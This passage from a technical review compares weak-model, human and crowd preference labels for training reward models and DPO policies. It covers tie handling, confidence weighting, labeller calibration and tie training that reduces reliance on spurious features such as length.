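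A check with GPT-4 supports this. Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge 100 pairs on which OPT-125M and the crowdworkers agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. GPT-4 judged each pair ten times, and Tao and Li recorded the share of verdicts that went to its more frequent choice. This share averaged 0.84 for the pairs with agreement and 0.66 for those with disagreement. Ten tosses of a fair coin would average 0.62, so GPT-4 had little stable preference on many of the pairs with disagreement. Labellers might have marked many of these pairs as ties if the rules had allowed it.

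### The judge and the human labels

The evidence that weak labels beat human ones comes largely from reward model scores. Two alternative reward models gave the same result, but reward models often favour the same kinds of response, and the weak labeller may favour them too. In one example, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowdworker chose a response that asked what the user meant by health benefits, and OPT-125M chose one that listed kale, broccoli and other vegetables. The gold reward was 3.25 for the question and 6.82 for the list, though a user might reasonably prefer either.

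With GPT-4 as judge, the advantage disappeared, and students trained on weak labels won close to 50% of the time against students trained on human labels. Each of the five comparisons used only 100 prompts, so it could have failed to detect a real difference of several percentage points.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used a similar set-up before adding its own method of weighting labels by confidence. Unweighted weak labels beat human labels on HH-RLHF as a whole and on its harmlessness subset, but the paper does not claim the same for helpfulness. It also used a reward model as judge and reported single runs.

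*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested a related method, labelling HH-RLHF pairs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people compared 250 pairs of responses from the finished models. With DPO, models trained on the probe's labels did worse than those trained on the original human labels, but clearly better than those trained on random labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO, they did better than both. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results are a reason not to treat a reward model's evaluation as a substitute for a person's.

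Noise in the human labels is another part of the explanation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. HH-RLHF has a single human label per pair, which may reflect one person's taste or a mistake. A model trained on thousands of such labels can partly average out individual tastes and mistakes.

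An agreement rate of 60.6% therefore doesn't mean that the weak labeller is right 60.6% of the time. Suppose the human labels are right with probability h, the weak ones with probability w, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = hw + (1 − h)(1 − w)

If h is 0.70, an agreement of 0.606 implies that w is about 0.77, so the weak labeller is more accurate than the human. If h is 0.80, w is only about 0.68. The two are equally accurate when h is about 0.73. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the weak labeller learned from people and will have picked up some of their biases. Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy, so these estimates of w are probably too high. The safest reading of Tao and Li's result is that their weak labels were about as useful as single crowdworker labels, a modest standard.

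### When weak comparisons do not help

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They studied the usual training sequence, in which a model first imitates example answers (demonstrations) and then trains with DPO on comparisons. They made both kinds of data unreliable.

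In most of their experiments, Ye and colleagues used a small model as the unreliable supervisor. They trained one copy of it to write demonstrations and another to pick the better of two responses. They then trained a larger model to imitate the demonstrations, had it generate pairs of responses, and trained it with DPO on the second copy's choices. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K) and database queries, which have answers a computer can check, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

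Students that imitated the small models' demonstrations did better than those models, though far worse than students trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then added little or nothing. With a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy on GSM8K was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four, even though Ye and colleagues had kept only the 15% of verdicts in which the supervisor was most confident. Variants of DPO designed for noisy labels did no better than 35.3% after four rounds.

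DPO did improve the same student when the comparisons came from an oracle that knew the correct answers, so the supervisor's labels were a large part of the problem. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to β, the constant that sets how strongly the student is held near its starting point. The student learned the supervisor's mistakes when β was small, but when β was large it could not move far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations.

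Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the weak labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace up to 15% of the demonstrations with new answers that the labeller preferred.
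5. Train a new student from the original base model on the revised set, and repeat.

On the same GSM8K task, accuracy rose to 38.5% after three rounds and was 37.9% after four. Refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings with small-model supervisors. The weak comparisons had some value, because replacing demonstrations without them made the students worse.

In a further test, people supplied the labels for 1,000 everyday instructions under time pressure, with one to two minutes to write each demonstration and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. With GPT-4o as judge, refinement again improved the student more than DPO did. The results most resembled those of the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still compare these answers well in under a minute. The test therefore provides little evidence about people who compare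 answers they cannot understand.

### Reconciling the two results

The studies used different baselines. Tao and Li asked whether weak labels are as good as human ones, while Ye and colleagues asked whether DPO on weak labels improves a student that has already learned by imitation. The answer to the first question can be yes and the answer to the second no without contradiction. Tao and Li measured gains over the untuned student, so their gains combine imitation with DPO, and the weak labels had also selected the responses that the student imitated. Iterative refinement also chooses better text to imitate. Weak comparisons may be more useful for choosing that text than for DPO, and both studies may have observed the same effect.

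The errors probably differed as well. OPT-125M mostly erred on close pairs of chat responses. In mathematics, a small model may consistently choose a neat solution with a wrong step and a wrong answer over one with the right answer. This kind of systematic error matters a great deal. An automatic check of the final answer will detect its effects, but a reward model that gives neat solutions high scores may miss them.

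Forced choice may also have hurt DPO in the mathematics experiments. If a student solves 36% of problems and its two attempts are independent, both answers are wrong in 41% of its pairs and both are right in 13%. Only the remaining 46% have one right answer and one wrong one, and the actual share is probably lower because a student tends to solve the same problems each time. Refinement avoided some of these ties by considering only new solutions whose final answer differed from the existing one.

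The labellers' training also differed. OPT-125M labelled pairs from the dataset it was trained on. Ye and colleagues' labellers learned to distinguish correct demonstrations from a small model's early attempts, then compared two responses from a stronger student. No experiment separates these explanations. Using Tao and Li's procedure with checked mathematics problems would be an obvious first step.

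Neither study trained a separate reward model on its weak labels. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their finding about DPO may not carry over to separate reward models.

### Crowd and model labels for reward models

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared labellers by training reward models on their labels. They took pairs from Chatbot Arena, removed the ties, and had Gemini 3 Flash pick the better response in each. Gemini agreed with the site's visitors on 68% of the pairs. They then trained half-billion-parameter reward models on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both, and tested them on pairs from a small, curated set of high-quality preferences.

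The human labels, which came from anonymous visitors, gave the lowest test loss, even though there were fewer than half as many of them. The labels from Gemini, a strong model, gave the highest, and the mixture fell in between.

However, loss depends on the size of the margins as well as the ranking. One model's labels vary less than a crowd's, so a reward model trained on them may become more confident, and confident mistakes add more to the loss. The Gemini labels might look better if the comparison used accuracy instead.

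The order changed when Driss and colleagues gave each training pair its own weight. They adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on other curated pairs that they did not use for testing. The Gemini labels then came close to the human ones, and the mixture beat both. Cheap labels can therefore add something to human labels, but a trainer needs a way to find the useful ones.

### Sending some pairs to people

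A trainer can also choose the labeller for each pair. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router that sends some pairs to people and the rest to a language model. Using MultiPref, whose 10,000 pairs have both human and model labels, they trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on any mixture of the two. The router picks the mixture with the best predicted performance.

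Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only model labels. The gain was 2% to 3% on other tests, in which the reward model picked the best of several responses. The approach also worked on preference datasets and base models that were not used to build the router. These results favour a mixture of labellers over either kind alone, and they apply directly to separate reward models.

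Miranda and colleagues found that prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. A possible reason is that a language model handles plainly harmless and plainly dangerous prompts well, while the hardest ones are too difficult for people as well. The finding also depends on the people they hired, and with other annotators, different prompts might have benefited most. Jha notes that MultiPref's creators assumed no variation within each group of annotators, and the experts' 50.1% disagreement rate contradicts this.

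### Choosing a labeller

Published rankings of labellers depend on the task, the judge and the people involved, so a trainer should run a small comparison before buying a large dataset. The first stage needs about 1,000 pairs, drawn from the kinds of prompt the assistant will face. Every candidate labeller judges every pair, and the models see each pair in both orders. The reference labels come from verified answers where they exist. For the remaining pairs, several experts label separately and then discuss their disagreements.

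A comparison of labellers should count errors separately for each type of pair, such as close pairs, pairs whose better response is shorter, pairs with a subtle factual mistake, and pairs that raise a safety concern. If a fifth of the pairs contain a subtle mistake, a labeller that is right on 80% of every type has the same overall accuracy as one that is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 40% of those with a mistake. On the pairs with a mistake, a reward model trained on the first labeller's choices learns to score the correct response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, while one trained on the second's learns to score the mistaken response higher by 0.41. Each type needs at least 200 pairs, because with 100 an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

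The next step is to have each candidate label the same few thousand pairs and to train a small reward model on each set. It is also worth training on as many labels as the same budget would buy from each candidate, and on a mixture of human and model labels. Each run needs several random seeds, since differences as small as those in Tao and Li's OPT-1.3B experiments can easily come from chance. All the reward models should be tested on pairs labelled by a source other than the candidates.

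If the training pairs have reference labels, Tao and Li's control is useful here too. It is a copy of those labels with enough reversed at random to make them only as accurate as the candidate's. If the candidate's labels train a better reward model than the control labels do, the candidate's errors probably fall on pairs where they matter little. If they train a worse one, the errors are systematic and more labels will not help.

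Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. Driss and colleagues found that weights learned with a half-billion-parameter reward model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, so some lessons about data carry over. They did not test whether the ranking of labellers also carries over, so a trainer placing a large order should repeat the comparison between the best two labellers at a larger model size. If the results are still too close to separate, the trainer can buy the cheaper labels and spend part of the saving on human labellers for the types of pair the cheaper labeller gets wrong most often.

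## Letting weak labellers decline pairs they cannot separate

A trainer can let a weak labeller decline pairs on which it would otherwise have to guess. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) claims in its abstract that labels from small models led to better alignment than forced choices by large models or human experts, provided that the small models could declare ties and training modelled the ties properly.

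The abstract explains this by a resolution limit, the smallest difference in quality that a given labeller can detect. It reports that pairs below this limit are common even in standard datasets, and argues that forcing labels on them adds noise. It concludes that respecting a labeller's limit matters more than making the labeller more capable. The limit resembles the threshold in the Rao-Kupper model, although the abstract doesn't say which model of ties the paper uses.

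According to the paper's lay summary, the method also sorts ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad". This distinction doesn't help train a reward model, since d should be near zero either way, but it might help train a policy. A trainer could add a term to a tie-aware DPO loss to make both answers more likely when they are good and less likely when they are bad. The abstract mentions objectives that steer the policy towards high-reward responses and limit unreliable updates, but it includes no formulas, scores, model names or explanation of how a labeller declares a tie. Its claims are about policies, not separate reward models.

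According to the abstract, the method will also use the ties in existing datasets without relabelling them. It can't find those ties from winners alone, because Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced labels don't reveal how many answers favoured neither response. It must also use other information, perhaps stored scores like those in UltraFeedback or a model's own margins.

### Accuracy against the number of labels

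This example shows how a weak labeller could outperform a strong one. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, 600 have a clear winner and 400 are close. The weak labeller picks the better response in 85% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, while the strong labeller does so in 92% and 60%.

| Labeller and rule | Labels kept | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, forced | 1,000 | 710 | 290 | 71.0% |
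| Weak, skips close pairs | 600 | 510 | 90 | 85.0% |
| Strong, forced | 1,000 | 792 | 208 | 79.2% |
| Strong, skips close pairs | 600 | 552 | 48 | 92.0% |

The weak labeller is more accurate on the pairs it chooses to label than the strong labeller is when it must label every pair. The weak labeller loses nothing by skipping the close pairs, because it got 200 of them right and 200 wrong, which is no better than chance. When the strong labeller skips close pairs, it loses 240 correct labels and avoids 160 wrong ones.

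Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since any labeller could score highly by answering only the ten easiest pairs. A common approximation treats N labels of accuracy p as equivalent to N(2p − 1)² perfect labels. On this measure, the weak labeller's set is equivalent to 176 perfect labels when it must choose on every pair and 294 when it can decline, while the strong labeller's is equivalent to 341 and 423. The strong labeller's forced labels are now slightly ahead of the weak labeller's selected ones. Another reasonable measure could reverse this small gap, so one has to train a reward model on each set to find out which is better.

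The example also assumes, optimistically, that both labellers know exactly which pairs are close. Suppose the weak labeller skips 300 of the 400 close pairs, but also 100 of the 600 clear ones. It keeps 500 clear pairs, with 425 correct, and 100 close pairs, with 50 correct. Its accuracy is 475 out of 600, or 79.2%, the same as the strong labeller's forced accuracy but with 400 fewer labels.

Some evidence suggests that people tend to declare ties when comparisons are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate for two models on Chatbot Arena and the size of users' preference between them. However, this correlation is based on the models' overall records, and it doesn't show whether a small model can recognise which individual pairs of responses are close.

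### What happens to the skipped pairs

Chen and colleagues call selecting only clear pairs wasteful, because it discards judgments that someone has already paid for. It may also discard pairs that matter later, because as an assistant improves, it produces fewer obviously bad answers and its reward model increasingly has to rank good ones against each other.

*From Individual to Common* (2026) gives a reason to keep close pairs. It introduces Donkey, a dataset of response pairs that differ only subtly, on questions without a verifiable answer. Language models trained on these pairs outperformed models trained on pairs with an obvious gap in quality. The paper also separates preferences shared by several judges from those of individual judges, and finds that models learn more per label from the shared ones.

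This is consistent with letting a weak labeller decline, because a pair can be valuable even if that labeller can't give a useful label for it. The trainer could pass the pair to better judges. In the example, one strong judge is right on only 60% of the close pairs, but a majority of five such judges would be right on 68% if their errors were independent. Collecting five labels per pair is expensive, so it makes most sense for the kinds of prompt the assistant will often face.

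A model can also learn to imitate a response from a skipped pair. Pang, Zhu and colleagues found that difficult pairs can destabilise training with preference losses such as DPO, but still help when used for imitation. Their method, MixDPO, orders the preference data from easy to hard.

### Comparing both labellers under both rules

To separate the benefit of ties from that of the labeller, a study needs four sets of labels, from weak and strong labellers, each with and without the option to tie. The last column of this table uses the accuracies from the example, where a tie means that the labeller skips a close pair.

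| Comparison | What it measures | Example, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeller, ties against forced | Value of ties to a weak labeller | +14.0 |
| Strong labeller, ties against forced | Value of ties to a strong labeller | +12.8 |
| Strong against weak, both forced | Value of capability without ties | +8.2 |
| Strong against weak, both with ties | Value of capability with ties | +7.0 |
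| Weak with ties against strong forced | Net effect of changing both | +5.8 |

The abstract of *When Labelers Stay Silent* reports only the comparison in the last row, and neither it nor the lay summary mentions a strong labeller that could also declare ties. A win for the weak labeller means that the tie option helped more than the step up in capability between those particular labellers. But it doesn't give the size of either effect, and having to pick a winner may have held the strong labeller back too. The result therefore can't support a general conclusion that permission to tie matters more than capability. In the example, the weak labeller wins this comparison, but the strong labeller with ties produces the best labels.

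The strong labeller's extra capability may also have added little to begin with. In Tao and Li's experiments, small models trained on part of a dataset matched human and GPT-4 labels under forced choice. If the same was true here, even a small benefit from ties would have put the weak labeller ahead.

The four sets should also share one training method. A tie-aware loss treats clear preferences differently from the Bradley-Terry loss, so if a study changes both the loss and the labels, it will be unclear which change helped. Sorting ties into good and bad also adds information that forced labels don't contain. A fair test would use the weak labeller's ties with and without this sorting, and let the strong labeller sort its ties too. It should also let the strong labeller choose which pairs to decline. If the strong labeller can detect smaller differences than the weak one, it will decline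 fewer pairs.

### Weighting each pair by confidence

Instead of either keeping or skipping a pair, a trainer can give it a weight between zero and one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* calls its version confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO). It has three steps:

1. **Train the labeller.** Turn a small language model into a reward model by training it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the human-labelled part of the dataset.
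2. **Label the remaining pairs.** The labeller scores both responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the winner. The difference between the scores is the labeller's margin m, which is never negative.
3. **Train the student.** Multiply each pair's loss by the weight w = 2(σ(m) − 0.5). The loss can be DPO's or that of a related method.

A margin of 0 gives a weight of 0, a margin of 0.2 gives about 0.10, and a margin of 2 gives about 0.76. σ(m) is the labeller's estimate of the probability p that its choice is right, so the weight equals p − (1 − p), the estimated chance of being right minus the estimated chance of being wrong.

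This weight is sensible if the estimates are accurate. In the example, the strong labeller's clear pairs would get a weight of 0.84 and its close pairs 0.20. Its 1,000 labels would then be worth about 439 perfect labels, compared with 423 if it skipped the close pairs and 341 if every label counted equally. The weak labeller's close pairs would get a weight of zero, which is the same as skipping them.

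One pair printed in the paper shows why the weight is useful. Both responses read "You're welcome." The human labeller had to choose a winner and picked one of them. The weak labeller picked the other, but with a weight of only 0.03.

### Results with small labellers

The labellers in the CW-PO experiments, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, had 125 million and half a billion parameters, and the students had 1.3 to 14 billion. The labellers agreed with the human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs from HH-RLHF and its harmlessness and helpfulness subsets. Each student's score is the percentage of test prompts on which a separate reward model preferred its answer to one from the same student before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

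A preliminary experiment filtered the pairs instead of weighting them, keeping only those on which the labeller was most confident. The scores in the table are averages over HH-RLHF and the two subsets.

| Training labels | OPT-1.3B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Weak, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Weak, most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Weak, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
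| Weak, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Both students did better with fewer, more confident labels. This is the best published evidence here that a weak labeller should decline some pairs, but it has the same gap as the claim about ties, because the human labels were not filtered. If human labels on the same 30% of pairs worked as well, the gain would come from choosing clear pairs, whoever labelled them. Testing this would need no new labels, since the labeller's margins and the human labels already exist for every pair.

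The paper favours weights partly because the best share of pairs to keep differed between datasets. The next table shows its results on HH-RLHF with DPO. The labeller learned from 30% of the human labels, and all students trained on the other 70% of the pairs.

| Student | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 71.5% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 55.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
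| OPT-6.7B | 56.1% | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| OPT-13B | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.4% | 55.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

Weighted weak labels beat unweighted human labels for seven of the eight students. They also beat Tao and Li's method for seven, but better labels probably account for some of that gain, because the comparison changes the labeller as well as the weights. In the CW-PO study, OPT-125M trained in Tao and Li's way agreed with 52.1% of the human labels on HH-RLHF, compared with 63.8% for CW-PO's labeller and 60.6% in Tao and Li's experiments.

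The choice of weighting function seems to matter too. With a Qwen2.5-7B student, the standard weight averaged 72.7%. Weighting by p itself averaged 69.4%. Because p never falls below 0.5, a guess still gets half the weight of a certain label. Two weights proportional to the margin and capped at 1 averaged 68.4% and 70.1%.

The paper's headline result, that 20% of the human labels were enough to beat all of them, is better read as a draw. A student trained on weighted labels from a labeller that had seen that 20% scored 70.3%, while ordinary DPO on the full human-labelled dataset scored 69.7%. Even if the test used all 3,805 HH-RLHF test prompts, each percentage would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. In another comparison on HH-RLHF, where the labeller had seen 30% of the human labels, OPT-1.3B did better with the full set of human labels, scoring 71.9% against 69.9%. Weighted labels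 did better in the other seven comparisons of that kind, which covered two students and four datasets.

Each result comes from a single training run, and scores vary considerably between experiments. OPT-1.3B trained on human HH-RLHF labels scores 64.4% in the filtering experiment and 71.5% in the comparison of students, a difference larger than most of the reported gains. The paper's standard deviations describe variation between parts of the test set, not between training runs.

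The human baseline has two further weaknesses. On UltraFeedback, the labels the paper calls human are GPT-4's scores. Each student also first learned to imitate the responses its own labels marked as better, so the percentages measure progress from different starting points. Comparing the students' rewards directly avoids the second problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the student trained on weighted labels got a higher reward than the one trained on human labels on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets tested.

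A reward model judged most of these results. The paper repeated some comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, and weighted labels beat the best alternative by 4.7 points on average. But the size of the improvement depended on the judge. On HH-RLHF, the OPT-13B student with weighted labels beat its starting point 61.3% of the time according to the reward model and only 51.9% according to GPT-4.

All of this evidence concerns policies. A trainer could multiply a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss by the same weight, but the only reward models in the study were the labellers, which were trained with an unweighted loss.

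### Lowering a weight or training on a tie

If a close pair is given a low weight, the student learns little from it. Labelling the pair a tie instead trains the student to score both responses equally.

Suppose the labeller prefers A with a margin of 0.2, and so gives A a 55% chance of being better. The table shows how each treatment changes the student's margin d. A positive number means the treatment pushes d up.

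| Treatment of the pair | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for A | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Skip the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label for A with weight 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.005 |
| Balanced tie | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Soft label of 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

At d = 0, the low weight and the soft label have the same effect. If the student already prefers A strongly, the weighted label still pushes d up slightly, but the soft label pulls it back towards 0.2. A soft label is exactly the sum of the other two treatments, a label for A with weight w and a balanced tie with weight 1 − w, so confidence weighting differs from it only in leaving out the tie.

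Whether to leave out a declined pair depends on why the labeller was unsure. Labelling it a tie is useful if the responses are about equal, but giving it a low weight is safer if the labeller couldn't follow them. In the example with imperfect skipping, the weak labeller declined 100 clear pairs, and training on them as ties would make the reward model give closer scores to responses that the strong labeller separates 92% of the time.

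Experiments give little guidance on whether to drop ties or train on them at a target of 0.5. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two, but for world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its ties were exact, meaning that both predictions in a pair had identical errors. With five runs for each condition, the differences were small, inconsistent across three environments, and mostly within the margin of error. Language models may behave differently, and world models have no equivalent of a labeller's preference for long answers.

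*PLC-DPO* learns during training how far to treat each pair as a tie. On UltraFeedback, it compared the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps in original score against the 20% with the largest, and found that the tie component suppressed strong updates on the small-gap pairs. The paper also replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal score, and concluded that the method could detect these artificial ties. But a judge assigned the scores, so neither test can distinguish responses that are equally good from responses whose difference the judge missed.

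*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* takes the opposite approach to CW-PO by adding ties to the training data, with balanced labels. Using a weak labeller's low-confidence pairs as these ties is risky unless someone has checked a sample of them.

### Checking the labeller's confidence

Skipping and weighting both assume that the labeller is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. The study describes its weight as well calibrated, but its argument shows only that the weight lies between zero and one. A well-calibrated labeller would, for example, get about 80% of pairs right when it assigns a probability of 80% to its labels.

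To test this, a trainer can have experts label a sample of pairs, group the pairs by the labeller's stated probability, and compare each group's average probability with the labeller's actual accuracy on it. With 200 pairs per group, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. A quicker check, which needs no groups, is to compare the labeller's average weight with its overall accuracy. A calibrated labeller that is right on 63.8% of pairs should have an average weight of about 0.28, and a much higher average means it is overconfident. The labellers in CW-PO may well be overconfident, because they were trained on the same data five times over.

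General overconfidence is easy to correct. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the labeller is right on only 70% of such pairs, the trainer can divide every margin by about 2.4, which lowers the weight of these pairs from 0.76 to 0.40. Dividing doesn't change the order of the pairs, so a rule that keeps the most confident 30% still keeps the same ones.

The reversed-order check from the collection procedure also suits large models that read both responses together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this check to evaluate finished models. If a judge prefers a response in one order and calls a tie in the other, that response still wins. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 left 25.3% of 150 pairs tied. A stricter rule for collecting training labels could require the same winner in both orders.

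Even the strict rule catches only some guesses. On the 400 close pairs, a judge that always picks the first response would contradict itself every time, so the trainer could remove all 400. A judge that guesses at random would choose the same response twice in about 200 of them, and those guesses would pass the check. The check can't detect guesses by the small labellers in CW-PO, because they score each response separately and the order can't affect the result. The study also tried a labeller that reads both responses together, but the student trained on its labels did worse, scoring 71.6% on HH-RLHF compared with 75.2%.

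Calibration can also fail when the responses change. In the CW-PO study, a Qwen2.5-3B student wrote new answers during training. The student scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF when the study's labeller judged these answers, and 85.3% when an existing reward model of similar size judged them. The study attributes the low score to the labeller's training on older responses, which differ from the student's. The calibration sample should therefore include responses from the model in training.

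Neither abstention nor weighting removes confident errors. In the original example, skipping the close pairs eliminates 200 of the weak labeller's 290 mistakes. The other 90 are on clear pairs, where Tao and Li's results suggest that mistakes do more harm. The CW-PO study also shows that a labeller can learn errors from its own training data. As the share of that data deliberately labelled to prefer harmful responses rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting, a smaller drop than the fall from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method.

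Someone has to read the cases where the weak labeller confidently disagrees with the human label to find out whether the labeller is wrong. In one example from the study, a user asks which foods curb the appetite. The weak labeller chose an answer that recommends salads, whole grains, beans and nuts, with a weight of 0.9995. The human label favours an answer about drinking water and exercising, but the labeller's choice seems better. In another example, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and the labeller gave a weight of 0.9999 to the reply "You can download it from your browser." The other reply recommends a website, and neither should be preferred with near certainty.

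Having experts label about 200 of the pairs the weak labeller is most confident about would show whether its errors have something in common. For example, most of the 90 remaining mistakes might be on pairs with a subtle factual error. Those pairs would need a different labeller. Raising the confidence threshold could increase the error rate, because it would keep them and discard less confident labels that are more often right.

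## Using ties to reduce reliance on irrelevant features

The ties discussed so far mostly keep close pairs from distorting the reward margin. A trainer can also add ties deliberately to teach a model that some feature of a response doesn't matter. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, a tie between them is direct evidence that length deserves no reward. Moya and colleagues call this tie training, and their theory in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* explains why a model needs it even when every label is correct.

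### How correct labels reward a spurious feature

Suppose that labellers judge only accuracy and never make a mistake, but more accurate responses tend to be longer. The labellers will then usually prefer the longer response, so a reward model that favours length will predict many of the labels correctly, even though the labellers ignored length.

The theory describes a simplified policy, called log-linear, which represents each response by a fixed list of features and computes a weighted sum of them. Training can change only the weights. Relevant features determine which response is better, and the rest are spurious. With DPO, the reward margin d between two responses is β times a sum over the features, where each term is the difference in that feature between the two responses multiplied by the change in its weight since the start of training.

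A second assumption is that margins stay well below 1. The logistic curve is then almost a straight line, so a label pulls on the margin with a force of about ½ − d/4. Training stops when the pulls on each weight cancel out on average, which gives

Σw = (2/β) μ

Here w is the list of weight changes, and μ is the list of average differences in each feature (preferred response minus rejected response). The table Σ contains the second moments, which are the average squared difference in each feature and the average product of the differences for each pair of features.

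Under the equation, a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Preferred responses may have more of it on average, which raises its weight directly. It may also correlate with a relevant feature, in which case training splits the weight between the two, not necessarily in proportion to their true importance.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. One exception is when the spurious feature's average difference is exactly what its correlation with the relevant features would predict. Ordinary logistic regression with unlimited data also gives spurious features no weight if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the model has access to everything that determines them. A language model seldom does. It relies on signs of accuracy, such as worked steps or specific figures, and if length gives further information about accuracy, rewarding length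 improves its predictions. The theory is therefore most worrying where quality is hard to judge from the text.

More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this reliance, because μ and Σ describe the source of the pairs and a larger sample only measures them more precisely. In the theory, the model's shortfall in use has two parts. The estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, while the rest depends on how much the correlations have changed since training. Rewarding length does little harm if long answers are still the accurate ones. But optimising an assistant against the reward model is likely to break that correlation, because the assistant can make its answers longer without making them more accurate.

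The small-margin assumption matters more for the size of the effect than for whether it occurs. In simulations with larger margins, the formula underestimated the spurious weights, but correcting for the flattening of the logistic curve made it agree with the simulations. The theory also covers separate reward models, at least linear ones, because their loss is DPO's with β = 1 and no reference model.

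### Two features and 30% ties

A small example makes the mechanism visible. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any dataset. Let accuracy be the relevant feature, length the spurious one, and β = 1. Preferred responses are ahead by 0.20 in accuracy and 0.16 in length on average. The average squared difference is 1.5 for each feature, and the average product of the two differences is 1.0. If a is the weight on accuracy and b the weight on length, the equation becomes

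1.5a + 1.0b = 0.40

1.0a + 1.5b = 0.32

The solution is a = 0.224 and b = 0.064. Without length in the model, a would be 0.40/1.5, or 0.267. Including length therefore gives it some weight and leaves accuracy with less than it should have.

Now let 30% of the training set consist of ties between equally accurate responses whose lengths differ, with an average squared difference of 2. A coin toss picks each nominal winner, so the ties add nothing to the average differences, and the right-hand sides shrink to 70% of their former values. Most of the left-hand side shrinks in the same way. The exception is the squared difference in length, which is now 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.65:

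1.05a + 0.70b = 0.28

0.70a + 1.65b = 0.224

This gives a = 0.246 and b = 0.032. The weight on length has halved, and the weight on accuracy has risen because the model now attributes to accuracy some of the preferences it had attributed to length. Unlike ties, a general penalty on large weights would also hold down the weight on accuracy.

The effect grows with the share of ties and with how much the tied responses differ in the spurious feature. For clear pairs with share p and average squared difference v, and ties with average squared difference u, Moya and colleagues derive an upper limit on the fraction of the spurious weight that remains:

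pv / (pv + (1 − p)u)

In the example, the limit is 64% and the actual figure is 49%. The formula assumes that all spurious features vary equally and independently, and the proof requires a further technical condition on how the features interact, so the formula isn't guaranteed to hold for every dataset. It closely fit the paper's simulations of linear models.

### What false ties teach

The calculation assumed that the tied responses were equally accurate. Suppose instead that the labeller can't detect errors and calls a tie whenever two responses are about the same length, and that some of those pairs differ in accuracy by as much as the genuine ties differed in length. The extra 0.6 in the equations then moves from length to accuracy, and the weights become 0.110 for accuracy and 0.140 for length. Length counts for more than accuracy, even though every clear preference in the dataset is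 still correct.

False ties can also differ in both features. The table compares four kinds of tie, each making up 30% of the training set, with an average squared difference of 2 in whichever features differ.

| Ties added | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Length relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.29 |
| Genuine, only length differs | 0.246 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
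| False, only accuracy differs | 0.110 | 0.140 | 1.27 |
| False, better response is shorter | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
| False, better response is longer | 0.165 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The last column matters most for ranking responses, because doubling both weights would leave every ranking unchanged. False ties in which the better response is also longer improve the value in that column, though they reduce the weight on accuracy by about a quarter.

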